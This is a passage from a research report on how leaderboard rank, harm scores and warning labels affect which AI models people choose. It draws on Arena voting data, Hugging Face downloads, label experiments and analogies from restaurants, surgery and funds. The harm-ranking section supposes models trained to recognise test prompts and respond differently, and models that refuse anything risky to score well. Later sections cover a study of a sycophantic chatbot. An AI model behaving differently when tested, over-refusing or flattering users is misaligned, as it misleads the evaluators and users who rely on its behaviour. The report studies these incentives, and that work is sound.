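Arena voters compare two randomly chosen models without knowing which models they are, so rank and brand have little chance to influence the votes. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) used about 85,000 of these comparisons from 2024 and 2025 to estimate what voters like. The method resembles the Bradley–Terry formula, but splits each model's strength into parts such as its benchmark scores and the length and tone of its answers.

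The table applies Caoui's estimates to two answers that are otherwise equal. The last column shows how often a voter with average tastes would choose the changed answer, excluding ties and votes that both answers were bad.

| Change to one answer | Estimated effect | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Its model scores 10 points higher on a 100-point capability index | 0.341 | 58% |
| It is longer by one standard deviation | 0.694 | 67% |
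| It includes a table | 0.207 | 55% |
| Its tone is tentative instead of neutral | −0.215 | 45% |
| Its sentiment is negative instead of neutral | −0.337 | 42% |

Voters tend to prefer models that do well on benchmarks, even without seeing the scores, so high-ranking models would have an advantage even if nobody looked at a leaderboard. Style also strongly affects their votes, although they favor longer answers partly because those answers are often more complete.

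Voters preferred models with high scores on coding benchmarks when they asked about code or mathematics, but often chose lower-scoring models for writing and casual conversation.

The votes can't show what people would choose in a shop or an office, where they also consider price and the effort of switching. Some people also become attached to a particular model. Caoui notes that OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after launching the more capable GPT-5 because many users preferred the older model's style.

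### Popular models on Hugging Face have better documentation

Downloads are another measure of demand, especially for open models. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared popular and unpopular models on Hugging Face, using data from February 2026. They narrowed about 2.7 million models to 66,909, mainly by removing those that were new or small or had fewer than two likes. They counted models in the top 10% by downloads over 30 days as popular, and those in the bottom 80% as unpopular.

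Wu and colleagues recorded 31 features of each model and trained a program to predict which ones were popular. Given one popular and one unpopular model, the program gave the popular one a higher score 86% of the time. The most useful features were mainly these:

- the length and detail of the documentation
- the number of files in the model's main folder
- the size of the model
- whether it was a quantized version, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory

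Popular models also had more code examples and more links to research papers and software projects. But large companies may both write better documentation and be better known, so a longer description alone might not win a developer more users. When the researchers trained the program on one type of contributor or task and tested it on another, its predictions were noticeably less accurate.

The study does not include leaderboard rank. One feature records whether a model's page reports any test results, but not how good they are.

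Hugging Face also lets visitors sort models by downloads or likes. This puts already popular models nearer the top, where more people may find and download them. Part of a model's popularity may come from this ranking, even if the model has never appeared on a capability leaderboard.

### Good models would rank high and get more use anyway

None of these studies isolates the effect of rank. Suppose model A ranks first and gets 60% of the use, while model B ranks second and gets 40%. That split could occur because A is better, and people who tried both would have split 60 to 40 without a leaderboard. It could also occur if the models are equally good and A gets the extra use because its name is at the top.

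Timing makes the effect of rank harder to isolate. A new model often gets press coverage, an introductory price and its first ranking within a few weeks. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that use of new models rises quickly and then levels off, also within weeks, so much of the growth comes while all of these influences are present.

Demirer and colleagues could deal with a similar problem for price because several companies often host the same open model at different prices. By comparing hosts of the same model on the same day, they estimated that a 1% higher price went with about 1.1% less use. OpenRouter itself sends some requests to cheaper hosts, so not all of this difference reflects customers' decisions. Comparing hosts would not work for rank, because a model has the same rank on every host.

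None of the four studies includes a harm score among the factors that might explain demand. Nagle and Yue mention safety only as a factor that benchmarks may miss and that might lead customers to prefer closed models. Caoui measures whether an answer sounds negative or tentative, but an answer that sounds positive and confident can still help someone commit fraud. None of the 31 features that Wu and colleagues use measures harm.

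Researchers could add harm scores to Nagle and Yue's calculation. If that shrank the gap between open and closed models, customers might be choosing closed models partly for safety. But they might instead be choosing well-known companies that happen to make safer models, so the result would not show that anyone had looked at a harm ranking.

### How to isolate the effect of rank

One way to test whether rank itself attracts users is to compare many pairs of models that are almost tied, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on Arena. If it does, the higher-ranked models should get more use on average. A single pair would not be enough evidence, because the two models also differ in price, speed and age.

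This approach needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual standard of evidence, a researcher needs about

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

pairs, where d is the effect on the logarithm of use and s is the standard deviation of the difference within pairs. If first place raises use by 20%, then d is 0.18. If s is 2, which would mean that near-tied models often differ sevenfold in use for other reasons, the study needs about 940 pairs. Following the same two models before and after they swap places removes many of those other differences. If that cuts s to 0.5, about 60 swaps would be enough. The values of s are invented, but they show why a few famous examples cannot settle the question.

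The best places to look for an effect of rank on use are where the page displays neighboring models differently. OpenRouter shows ten models until a visitor asks for more, so the eleventh is much easier to miss than the tenth. The effect may be smaller between other neighboring positions. For example, Arena used to give the same rank to models it could not separate statistically, so when two of them swapped places, their order on the page changed but their rank numbers did not.

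The comparison also assumes that developers can't control which side of the line they land on. If the companies best at gaining one last point are also the best at marketing, their models would get more use from both the higher rank and the marketing.

Researchers could also study whether rank affects use by looking at changes in a leaderboard's rules. In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which changed many models' ranks without changing the models. A researcher could check whether downloads grew faster for models that rose than for models that fell. However, the new tests also gave people new information about quality, which may have affected downloads. Rankings by mean win rate allow a better comparison, because adding a third model can make two others swap places without anyone learning anything new about those two.

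Researchers could also study what happens when a leaderboard opens or closes. Hugging Face closed the Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025. Suppose monthly downloads of its leading models then fell from 100,000 to 70,000, while downloads of similar models that had never been listed fell from 100,000 to 80,000. The extra fall of 10,000 would be the estimated effect of losing the leaderboard, assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The launch of Microsoft's safety leaderboard would allow a similar comparison for harm.

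The clearest evidence would come from an experiment in which a marketplace showed near-tied models in one order to a randomly chosen half of its visitors and in the opposite order to the rest. Any difference in use beyond random variation would then come from the order. The experiment would still miss some effects of rank, such as use prompted by news stories about the leading model or by recommendations from colleagues who had seen it at the top.

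### Developers work hard to rank well

Developers act as if a high rank is valuable. Caoui notes that companies often cite their Arena results when they announce and promote models. Arena also tests some models before release, so developers can learn what voters think of a version the public does not know about.

Singh and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's contests, which can help a developer train a model to please Arena's voters. LMArena disputed some of the findings.

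A developer can improve a model's rank through luck alone by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. In the example from LMArena's rating code, one model's rating had a margin of error of 16 points either way, which means a standard error of about 8. If a developer tested 27 equally good versions with that much uncertainty, the highest score would be about 16 points above their true level on average, more than three times the gap between second and third place in the same example. The published rating would stay too high at least until new votes corrected it.

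Developers can also enter a version that suits the voters. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that differed from the one it released for download. Of the nine Meta models in Caoui's sample, which included both versions, the experimental one wrote the longest and most upbeat answers and used the simplest words. Voters tended to favor longer answers. A practitioner who downloaded Maverick because of the experimental version's rank would have got a different model.

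Answers on Arena changed in general between mid-2024 and mid-2025:

| Feature of answers | June–August 2024 | April–July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 563 | 995 |
| Passages in bold per answer | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Answers with a table | 2% | 10% |
| Answers with an emoji | 2% | 15% |
| Answers with a positive tone | 12% | 18% |

Most of these features attract votes, so developers may have made the changes to compete for rank. They could also have made them to please paying customers, since ordinary users may like the same features. Arena also corrects its ratings for some features of style, which reduces how much a model's rating gains from more bold text.

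### A few votes can change first place

The top places on an arena often depend on very few votes. In the 2025 data that Caoui used, the 52 models averaged about 5,200 contests each. A one-point gap in ratings corresponds to a difference of roughly a tenth of a percentage point in win rate, so turning about five of a model's losses into wins would close the gap.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing just 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. They deliberately chose the most influential votes, and removing the same number at random would rarely have mattered. The result still shows that the leading models had very close scores.

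Such small margins make interference tempting. A developer's employees could try to recognise their own model by its style and vote for it, although Arena removes some suspicious votes. With margins this small, a company may also gain or lose first place by chance, so if customers respond strongly to first place, some are choosing a model because of a handful of votes.

Developers' efforts to raise their rank show that they value it, but not that it brings them more users. They may want a high rank to impress investors, attract staff or get press coverage. If private tests are cheap, even a small chance of extra sales could also justify them. If a company spent millions on improving its rank, that would be better evidence that it believed a higher rank brings more users, but wouldn't show that the belief was correct.

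### Harm rankings could invite the same conduct

A developer could use many of the same methods to do well in a harm ranking. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model on 735 harmful requests each, and every version has the same true rate of helping, 15%. By chance alone, the best version would have a measured rate of about 12.4%, which might be enough to move it up several places.

The developer could also submit a version that is unusually cautious or has extra filters, then sell a different one. If the test prompts are public, it could train the model to refuse those prompts without making it safer in other situations. Secret prompts, like those in MLCommons' official tests, make this harder. Operators could reduce the other problems by testing the version that customers can buy and publishing every result, including those a developer would like to withdraw.

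A harm ranking that ignores over-refusal would give developers a reason to make their models refuse anything that looks risky. On Arena, by contrast, tentative answers tend to lose votes, so developers competing for rank have a reason to make their models sound more confident. A developer who wanted to do well in both rankings might train the model to recognise test prompts and respond to them differently.

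Some attempts to climb a harm ranking would be useful. If a developer trains a model to refuse to help with scams, and it also refuses to help with scams that are not in the test, potential victims benefit even if the developer cared only about rank. Similarly, users benefit when a developer improves a model's mathematics to do well on a benchmark. How much good this competition does depends on how closely the test matches the harm people want to prevent.

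Developers also have less reason to manipulate a ranking that few customers use. If a harm ranking is rarely manipulated, it could be well designed, or it could be that nobody thinks it affects sales. If customers began to choose models by their harm scores, developers would have more reason both to make their models safer and to cheat.

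## Do people choose differently when harm is shown on its own?

Studies of how much people use each model leave out harm scores, so they can't show whether harm information would change anyone's choice. Experiments can, because researchers control who sees the information. Several have tested how people respond to labels about an AI system's energy use, bias or handling of data, though none has tested a public harm leaderboard. There is evidence of real behaviour from other markets, where governments and companies have published ratings of restaurants, surgeons and investment funds.

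The results depend partly on who would suffer the harm. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant avoids getting ill. Someone who avoids a model that helps with fraud protects strangers, and may get worse answers in return. With AI, the same harm can fall on different people depending on who chooses the model:

| Harm | Who suffers if people choose for themselves | Who suffers if a company chooses for its customers |
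|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | The user | Customers, who may then sue or leave |
| Leaks of personal data | The user | Customers, and perhaps the company |
| Worse answers for one group | The user, if they belong to it | Some of the customers |
| Help with fraud | The victims | The victims |
| Carbon emissions | Everyone | Everyone |

### People say they would pay to avoid harm to themselves

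Zhu (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, tested labels for an imaginary smartwatch and phone app that detects an irregular heartbeat. In the main experiment, 340 US patients compared 16 pairs of labels and said which device they would be more likely to use. The table shows how much each piece of information raised the chance that they would pick a device:

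| Information on the label | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A health care provider checks the results | 17.9 |
| The device improves on usual care | 15.6 |
| Accuracy is high instead of low | 14.9 |
| A regulator has approved it | 13.3 |
| Patients must opt in to data sharing, instead of opting out | 10.9 |
| Medical experts endorse it | 9.0 |
| Validation is external instead of internal | 3.6 |
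| Safety checks are proactive instead of reactive | 0.7 (not statistically significant) |

The last row does not show that patients ignore safety. The label described how the company would check for faults but gave no failure rate, and patients may have found the difference hard to judge. Accuracy is also a safety measure for a device like this, because a missed heart problem can harm the patient.

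Oversight by a health care provider added 25 points among patients who knew little about AI but only 10 among those who knew it well. People who can't assess a system themselves may rely more on someone they trust to do it. That would make a harm ranking from a trusted organisation more influential, though the study didn't test one.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 US users of AI assistants to choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and privacy terms. The study calculated the dollar value of each term by dividing its effect on people's choices by the effect of a one-dollar price change. On average, users valued a promise that no person would read their conversations at $11.20 a month, answers without sponsored content at $6.46, and a promise not to train models on their conversations at $2.97.

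Their past behaviour suggests real sales would be lower. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trained models on what they wrote.

Zou, who works for the company Profound, concludes that people fail to act because they lack information, not because they don't care. Users who knew the training policy had adopted 0.34 more privacy tools, out of five, than otherwise similar users. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with 0.17 more. By these figures, though, the most concerned users would have adopted 0.67 more tools than the least concerned, about twice the difference for knowing the policy. Some people may learn the policy while changing their privacy settings, so telling everyone about it might have less effect than the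 survey suggests.

People are sometimes willing to pay to act on these preferences. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants said how much they would pay for a label showing whether an AI system handled personal data safely, with a financial incentive to answer honestly. On average, they offered at least as much as the label was worth in theory. However, the label was always right, whereas any harm leaderboard could contain errors.

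### An energy label changed about a third of choices

Energy use is a better test of concern for others, because the damage from emissions spreads far beyond the user. Ioku and colleagues asked 833 Japanese adults to choose between imaginary assistants that differed in transparency, user satisfaction, monthly cost and energy use. According to Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024), transparency affected their choices most, with people preferring assistants that clearly explained their decisions. User satisfaction, the study's measure of performance, mattered more than energy use. The university's summary ranks these preferences but doesn't give their size, so it doesn't show how much performance people would give up to save energy.

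Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, came closer to testing a real choice by asking 365 UK adults to pick one of two AI models and then use it. Both models had the same invented name, but one had five stars for performance and the other had three. About half the participants saw only the stars. The rest also saw an energy label like those on European fridges, with an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star model.

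Without the label, 4.7% of people chose the three-star model, compared with 39.3% with it. The difference is almost 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points. The label had a stronger effect on people who cared more about the environment.

This is the best evidence so far that a measure of harm to others can change which model people choose. But the choice was unusually easy, because participants saw two models and two ratings, and nothing important depended on the answers they got. They may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Even so, 61% of those who saw the label chose the model with more stars and higher energy use.

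The label may also have made people less satisfied with the efficient option. Among participants who saw the label, those who picked that option had a median satisfaction score of 5.33, against 6.00 for the others, even though both options secretly ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people who expect lower quality believe they are getting it. That is plausible, but participants chose their own option, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how strictly they rate things. If the effect is real, a practitioner who chose a safer model with a lower capability rank might get complaints even if its answers were just as good.

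In *The Generative Energy Arena (GEA)*, Arriaga, Martínez and colleagues (2025) tested whether information about energy use changes which model people choose. Visitors to the arena asked a question and chose between answers from a larger and a smaller model of the same family. Those who preferred the larger model's answer were then told that the smaller model had used less energy and asked whether they would switch, "assuming a loss in quality". About 46% said they would.

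The site asked this question only of people who had picked the larger model, so the energy information could only reduce that model's votes. The site also had no control group to show how many people would switch simply because someone asked them to reconsider. At least 83% of the 694 questions probably came from students on an online course, who had to use the arena for an assignment.

Arriaga and colleagues report that the smaller models won more than 75% of contests once voters knew about energy use. That figure also counts every tie as a win for the smaller model:

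new win rate of small model = old win rate + tie rate + (win rate of large model × share who switch)

Suppose each model wins 40% of contests at first and the other 20% are ties. If 46% of the larger model's voters switch, the smaller model's win rate rises from 40% to 78.4%. Of that increase, 18.4 points come from voters who switched and 20 come from counting the ties as wins for the smaller model.

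### People put up with bias that benefits them

*My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) compared harm to the chooser with harm to others in a single experiment. In it, 1,326 people in the US chose between two models that invest money. The fair model gave men and women the same return, while the biased one had a higher average return but gave one gender more. In one round, the fair model returned 50% to everyone, and the biased one returned 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%.

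Half of the participants invested for themselves and half for a client whose gender they did not know. The table shows how often they chose the fair model:

| | Bias favours the participant's gender | Bias hurts the participant's gender |
|---|---|---|
| Investing for themselves | 21.7% | 59.0% |
| Investing for a client | 38.3% | 50.1% |

When the bias worked in their favour, only about one in five people investing for themselves chose the fair model. The 59.0% is weaker evidence that people care about fairness, because many people in that group also earned more by choosing the fair model. In the example above, a man would get 50% instead of 40%.

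The second row may be closer to a practitioner's situation, since practitioners usually choose a model for an organisation. People investing for a client were more willing to give up return for fairness when they themselves belonged to the favoured group. But the client might have belonged to the disfavoured group, so choosing the fair model also protected the client from a poor return. A company whose customers mostly belong to the favoured group would have less reason to choose the fair model.

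In a second experiment, with 410 people, more participants chose the fair model when the biased model's gap between genders was larger. When the biased model returned 55% to one gender and 65% to the other, 26% of participants chose the fair model. That share rose to 58% when the biased model returned 35% and 85%, which gives the same average of 60%.

A third experiment, with 209 people, tested a warning label. Participants saw bar charts of each model's returns and, in some rounds, a warning that one model was "unfair to a specific gender". With no warning, 38.0% chose the fair model. The figure rose to 54.2% when the warning was on the biased model and fell to 25.4% when the researchers put it on the fair model instead. The charts showed the true returns in every round, so the false warning led some people to choose against the data they could see.

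Participants in these experiments all received the same pay, whatever they chose. People choosing with their own savings might have given up less for fairness.

### Practitioners followed whichever fairness measure they saw

Most of these experiments recruited members of the public, but Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification*, recruited 24 people from universities and companies who had experience of AI. They asked each participant to imagine running a social media site and to choose one of three models to detect abusive comments.

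| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, averaged over abusive and harmless comments | 89.6% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Comments with the same verdict after a swap of identity words | 49.7% | 73.6% | 72.3% |
| Average accuracy gap for comments that mention minorities | 6.0 points | 4.5 points | 4.6 points |

A higher score is better in the first two rows and a lower one in the third. Model A is slightly more accurate, but half of its verdicts could change if, for example, someone replaced "American" with "gay". B and C are almost identical.

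Participants, who did not see this table, first picked a model from accuracy figures alone. They then saw accuracy on comments about particular minorities, then some sentences with the identity words swapped, and finally the results of tests they could design themselves. They picked again after each step.

| What participants had just seen | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 21 | 1 | 2 |
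| Accuracy for minority groups | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Sentences with identity words swapped | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| Results of their own tests | 9 | 11 | 4 |

The number of participants choosing the most accurate model fell from 21 to 9. They gave up little by switching, since the fairer models were only 1.3 points less accurate. All participants saw the pages in the same order, so some may have changed their answer because they took the repeated question as a hint that they should. Twelve had work experience or education in AI fairness and two more had extensive research experience, so the group was probably more receptive than most practitioners.

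The switch between B and C is more striking because the two models are about equally fair. Twelve people picked C after seeing the page on minority groups, but only one did after seeing the page of swapped words. The fairness test an operator chooses may therefore decide which of the fairer models people pick.

Participants trying to protect the same minority groups also drew different conclusions from the fairness figures. All ten participants who stayed with Model A after the second page said it was better at catching abuse aimed at minorities. Others preferred Model C because it removed fewer harmless comments that mentioned those groups.

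### A warning can lower trust without changing behaviour

People can believe a warning and still carry on as before. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested this with chatbots that flatter their users (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026). They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

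One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. One banner said only that the chatbot was AI. A second added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third also warned that this could damage their relationships and well-being.

| Effect compared with no label | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its effects |
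|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

An effect of −0.18 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary, is small. If you picked at random one person who saw the warning and one who saw no label, the first would trust the chatbot less about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The banner that said only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any outcome.

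Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings did not reduce the flattery's influence. Their experiment shows that neither warning made a large difference, but it does not rule out a small one. They had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 were too small to matter, but the confidence interval for the first warning's effect on people's belief that they were right extends to −0.19.

Participants also had no other chatbot to choose, so the experiment did not test model selection directly. The closest measure was how likely they were to use the chatbot again, which fell slightly. If they could have switched easily to a less flattering model, they might have done so, or they might have stayed because flattery is pleasant. This is a reason to test a leaderboard by measuring which model people go on to use instead of asking whether a harm score changed their opinion of it.

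### Restaurant grades warn the person who chooses

Inspectors in Los Angeles County had long scored restaurants' hygiene out of 100, but few customers saw the results. In January 1998 the county introduced cards for restaurants to display by the door, with an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared restaurants' revenue and inspection scores before and after the change. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores also improved, and the paper estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%.

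The health result has not held up. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used more data and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grade cards were introduced. Illness then fell across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading. This does not affect the findings on revenue.

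Grades can also become less informative over time. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so diners learned almost nothing from the grade card. Similarly, a practitioner learns little from a harm test on which every model scores 98%.

Diners are well placed to respond to a restaurant's card because it is simple, they see it just before choosing, and they are the ones at risk. They can often find similar food and prices on the same street. A company that has built its software around one AI model can't switch so easily, and the people harmed by the model may not even be the company's customers.

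### Surgeons' report cards had a perverse effect

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill each patient was, but a surgeon could know things about a patient that the adjustment missed. That gave surgeons a reason to turn down the patients most likely to die.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found signs of this in *Is More Information Better?*. They compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. After the report cards came out, bypass patients in the two states were healthier before surgery, with roughly 4–5% lower hospital spending in the previous year. Outcomes for sicker patients got worse. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

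Peterson and colleagues (1998) had reached a more favourable view in *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling*. They found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among elderly patients in New York, compared with 19% nationally. But deaths after surgery also fall when surgeons turn away the sickest people, even if no operation becomes safer. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by also following heart attack patients who never had an operation.

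A model that refuses any question about drugs or self-harm is like a surgeon who avoids difficult cases. Some harm rankings count over-refusal, and a surgeon's report card could likewise count the patients the surgeon turned away.

The report cards did affect where some patients went. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, found that New York hospitals with unusually high death rates lost about a tenth of their bypass patients in the year after the state identified them. Hospitals with unusually low death rates gained no clear advantage. Practitioners describe a similar pattern with AI benchmarks, in which bad scores carry more weight than good ones.

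### Fund ratings are the closest case of harm to others

In March 2016 Morningstar, a company that rates investments, began giving funds one to five globes for sustainability. The rating depended on how the companies in each fund managed environmental, social and governance risks. The best tenth of funds in each category got five globes and the worst tenth got one.

In *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, Hartzmark and Sussman (2019) tracked the money going into and out of US funds over the following months. They estimated that five-globe ratings brought in more than $24 billion in total and that one-globe ratings drove out more than $12 billion. This suggests that a rating can influence people's choices even when most of the harm, as with pollution, falls on others.

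Investors may also have had a selfish reason. In a separate experiment, Hartzmark and Sussman found that people expected funds with more globes to earn higher returns, though those funds did not actually do so. If some investors moved their money because they expected to profit, the billions moved overstate how much investors would give up for other people's benefit.

A harm score next to a capability score makes that belief harder to hold, because readers can see how much capability they would give up by choosing the safer model. Klesel and Messer's participants could make a similar comparison, since they saw performance stars beside the energy grade. Investors who looked only at the globes could still hope that choosing a sustainable fund wouldn't lower their returns.

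The effect on funds also faded. Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2024), in *Sustainability or Performance?*, found that fund managers responded to the ratings by buying more sustainable shares to attract investors, but those purchases lowered the funds' returns. Eventually the globes stopped affecting where investors put their money, and managers stopped trading to earn them. An early jump in the use of safer models could likewise disappear if users found that those models did worse work.

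### A grade in plain view works better than a report elsewhere

College rankings provide the clearest evidence that presentation affects people's choices. For years, *U.S. News & World Report* numbered its top group of colleges by rank and listed the next group alphabetically. It printed data on both groups and explained its method, so a determined reader could roughly rank the second group too.

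*Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) measured the effect of a college's rank separately from the effect of the data behind it, using changes in which colleges a magazine ranked by number. A college that rose one numbered place received about 1% more applications. When the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, differences in their underlying quality had no detectable effect on applications, even though it still published the data. Few decisions are as expensive as choosing a college, yet few applicants used the data to work out the ranks themselves.

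When rankings are this influential, institutions also have a reason to cheat. In 2022, Columbia University dropped from second to 18th in the *U.S. News* ranking after one of its mathematicians showed that some of the figures the university had supplied were wrong.

People responded to the fund ratings much as they did to the college rankings. Morningstar published a percentile for each fund as well as its globes, but Hartzmark and Sussman found that investors mostly responded to the top and bottom globe ratings and paid little attention to finer differences. A fund just inside the top tenth therefore gained far more investment than one just outside it, although the two were almost equally sustainable.

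A detailed report that people have to look for can go almost unread. Schneider and Epstein (1998), in *Use of Public Performance Reports*, surveyed 474 Pennsylvania patients who had undergone bypass surgery. Only 12% had known about the state's report before their operation. Fewer than 1% both knew the correct rating of their surgeon or hospital and said it had at least moderately affected their choice. Some were probably too ill to compare surgeons, but choosing a surgeon matters more to most people than choosing an AI model.

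These cases suggest that a harm ranking on its own website would reach few practitioners, and that a column of unsorted harm scores might do little better. A grade beside each model's name, in the list people choose from, would have the best chance of changing their choices. Microsoft's safety leaderboard comes close to this design.

Practitioners seem to like simple labels too. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people with varying AI experience, including software developers, researchers and managers. The interviewees first saw labels giving a model's accuracy and energy use, then longer descriptions such as a research paper, a model card and a blog article. They found the labels easier to understand, and some began to pay more attention to energy use.

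The interviewees had answered a public call about AI labels, and five had worked with at least one of the researchers, so they may have been unusually favourable. They gave opinions about labels without having to choose a model for a real project. Some misunderstood parts of the labels or wanted more detail than a label could hold, so Fischer and colleagues recommended interactive versions that readers can adapt. Trust depended on how easy a label was to use and who vouched for it, and the interviewees disagreed over whether developers or an outside body should certify the developers' models.
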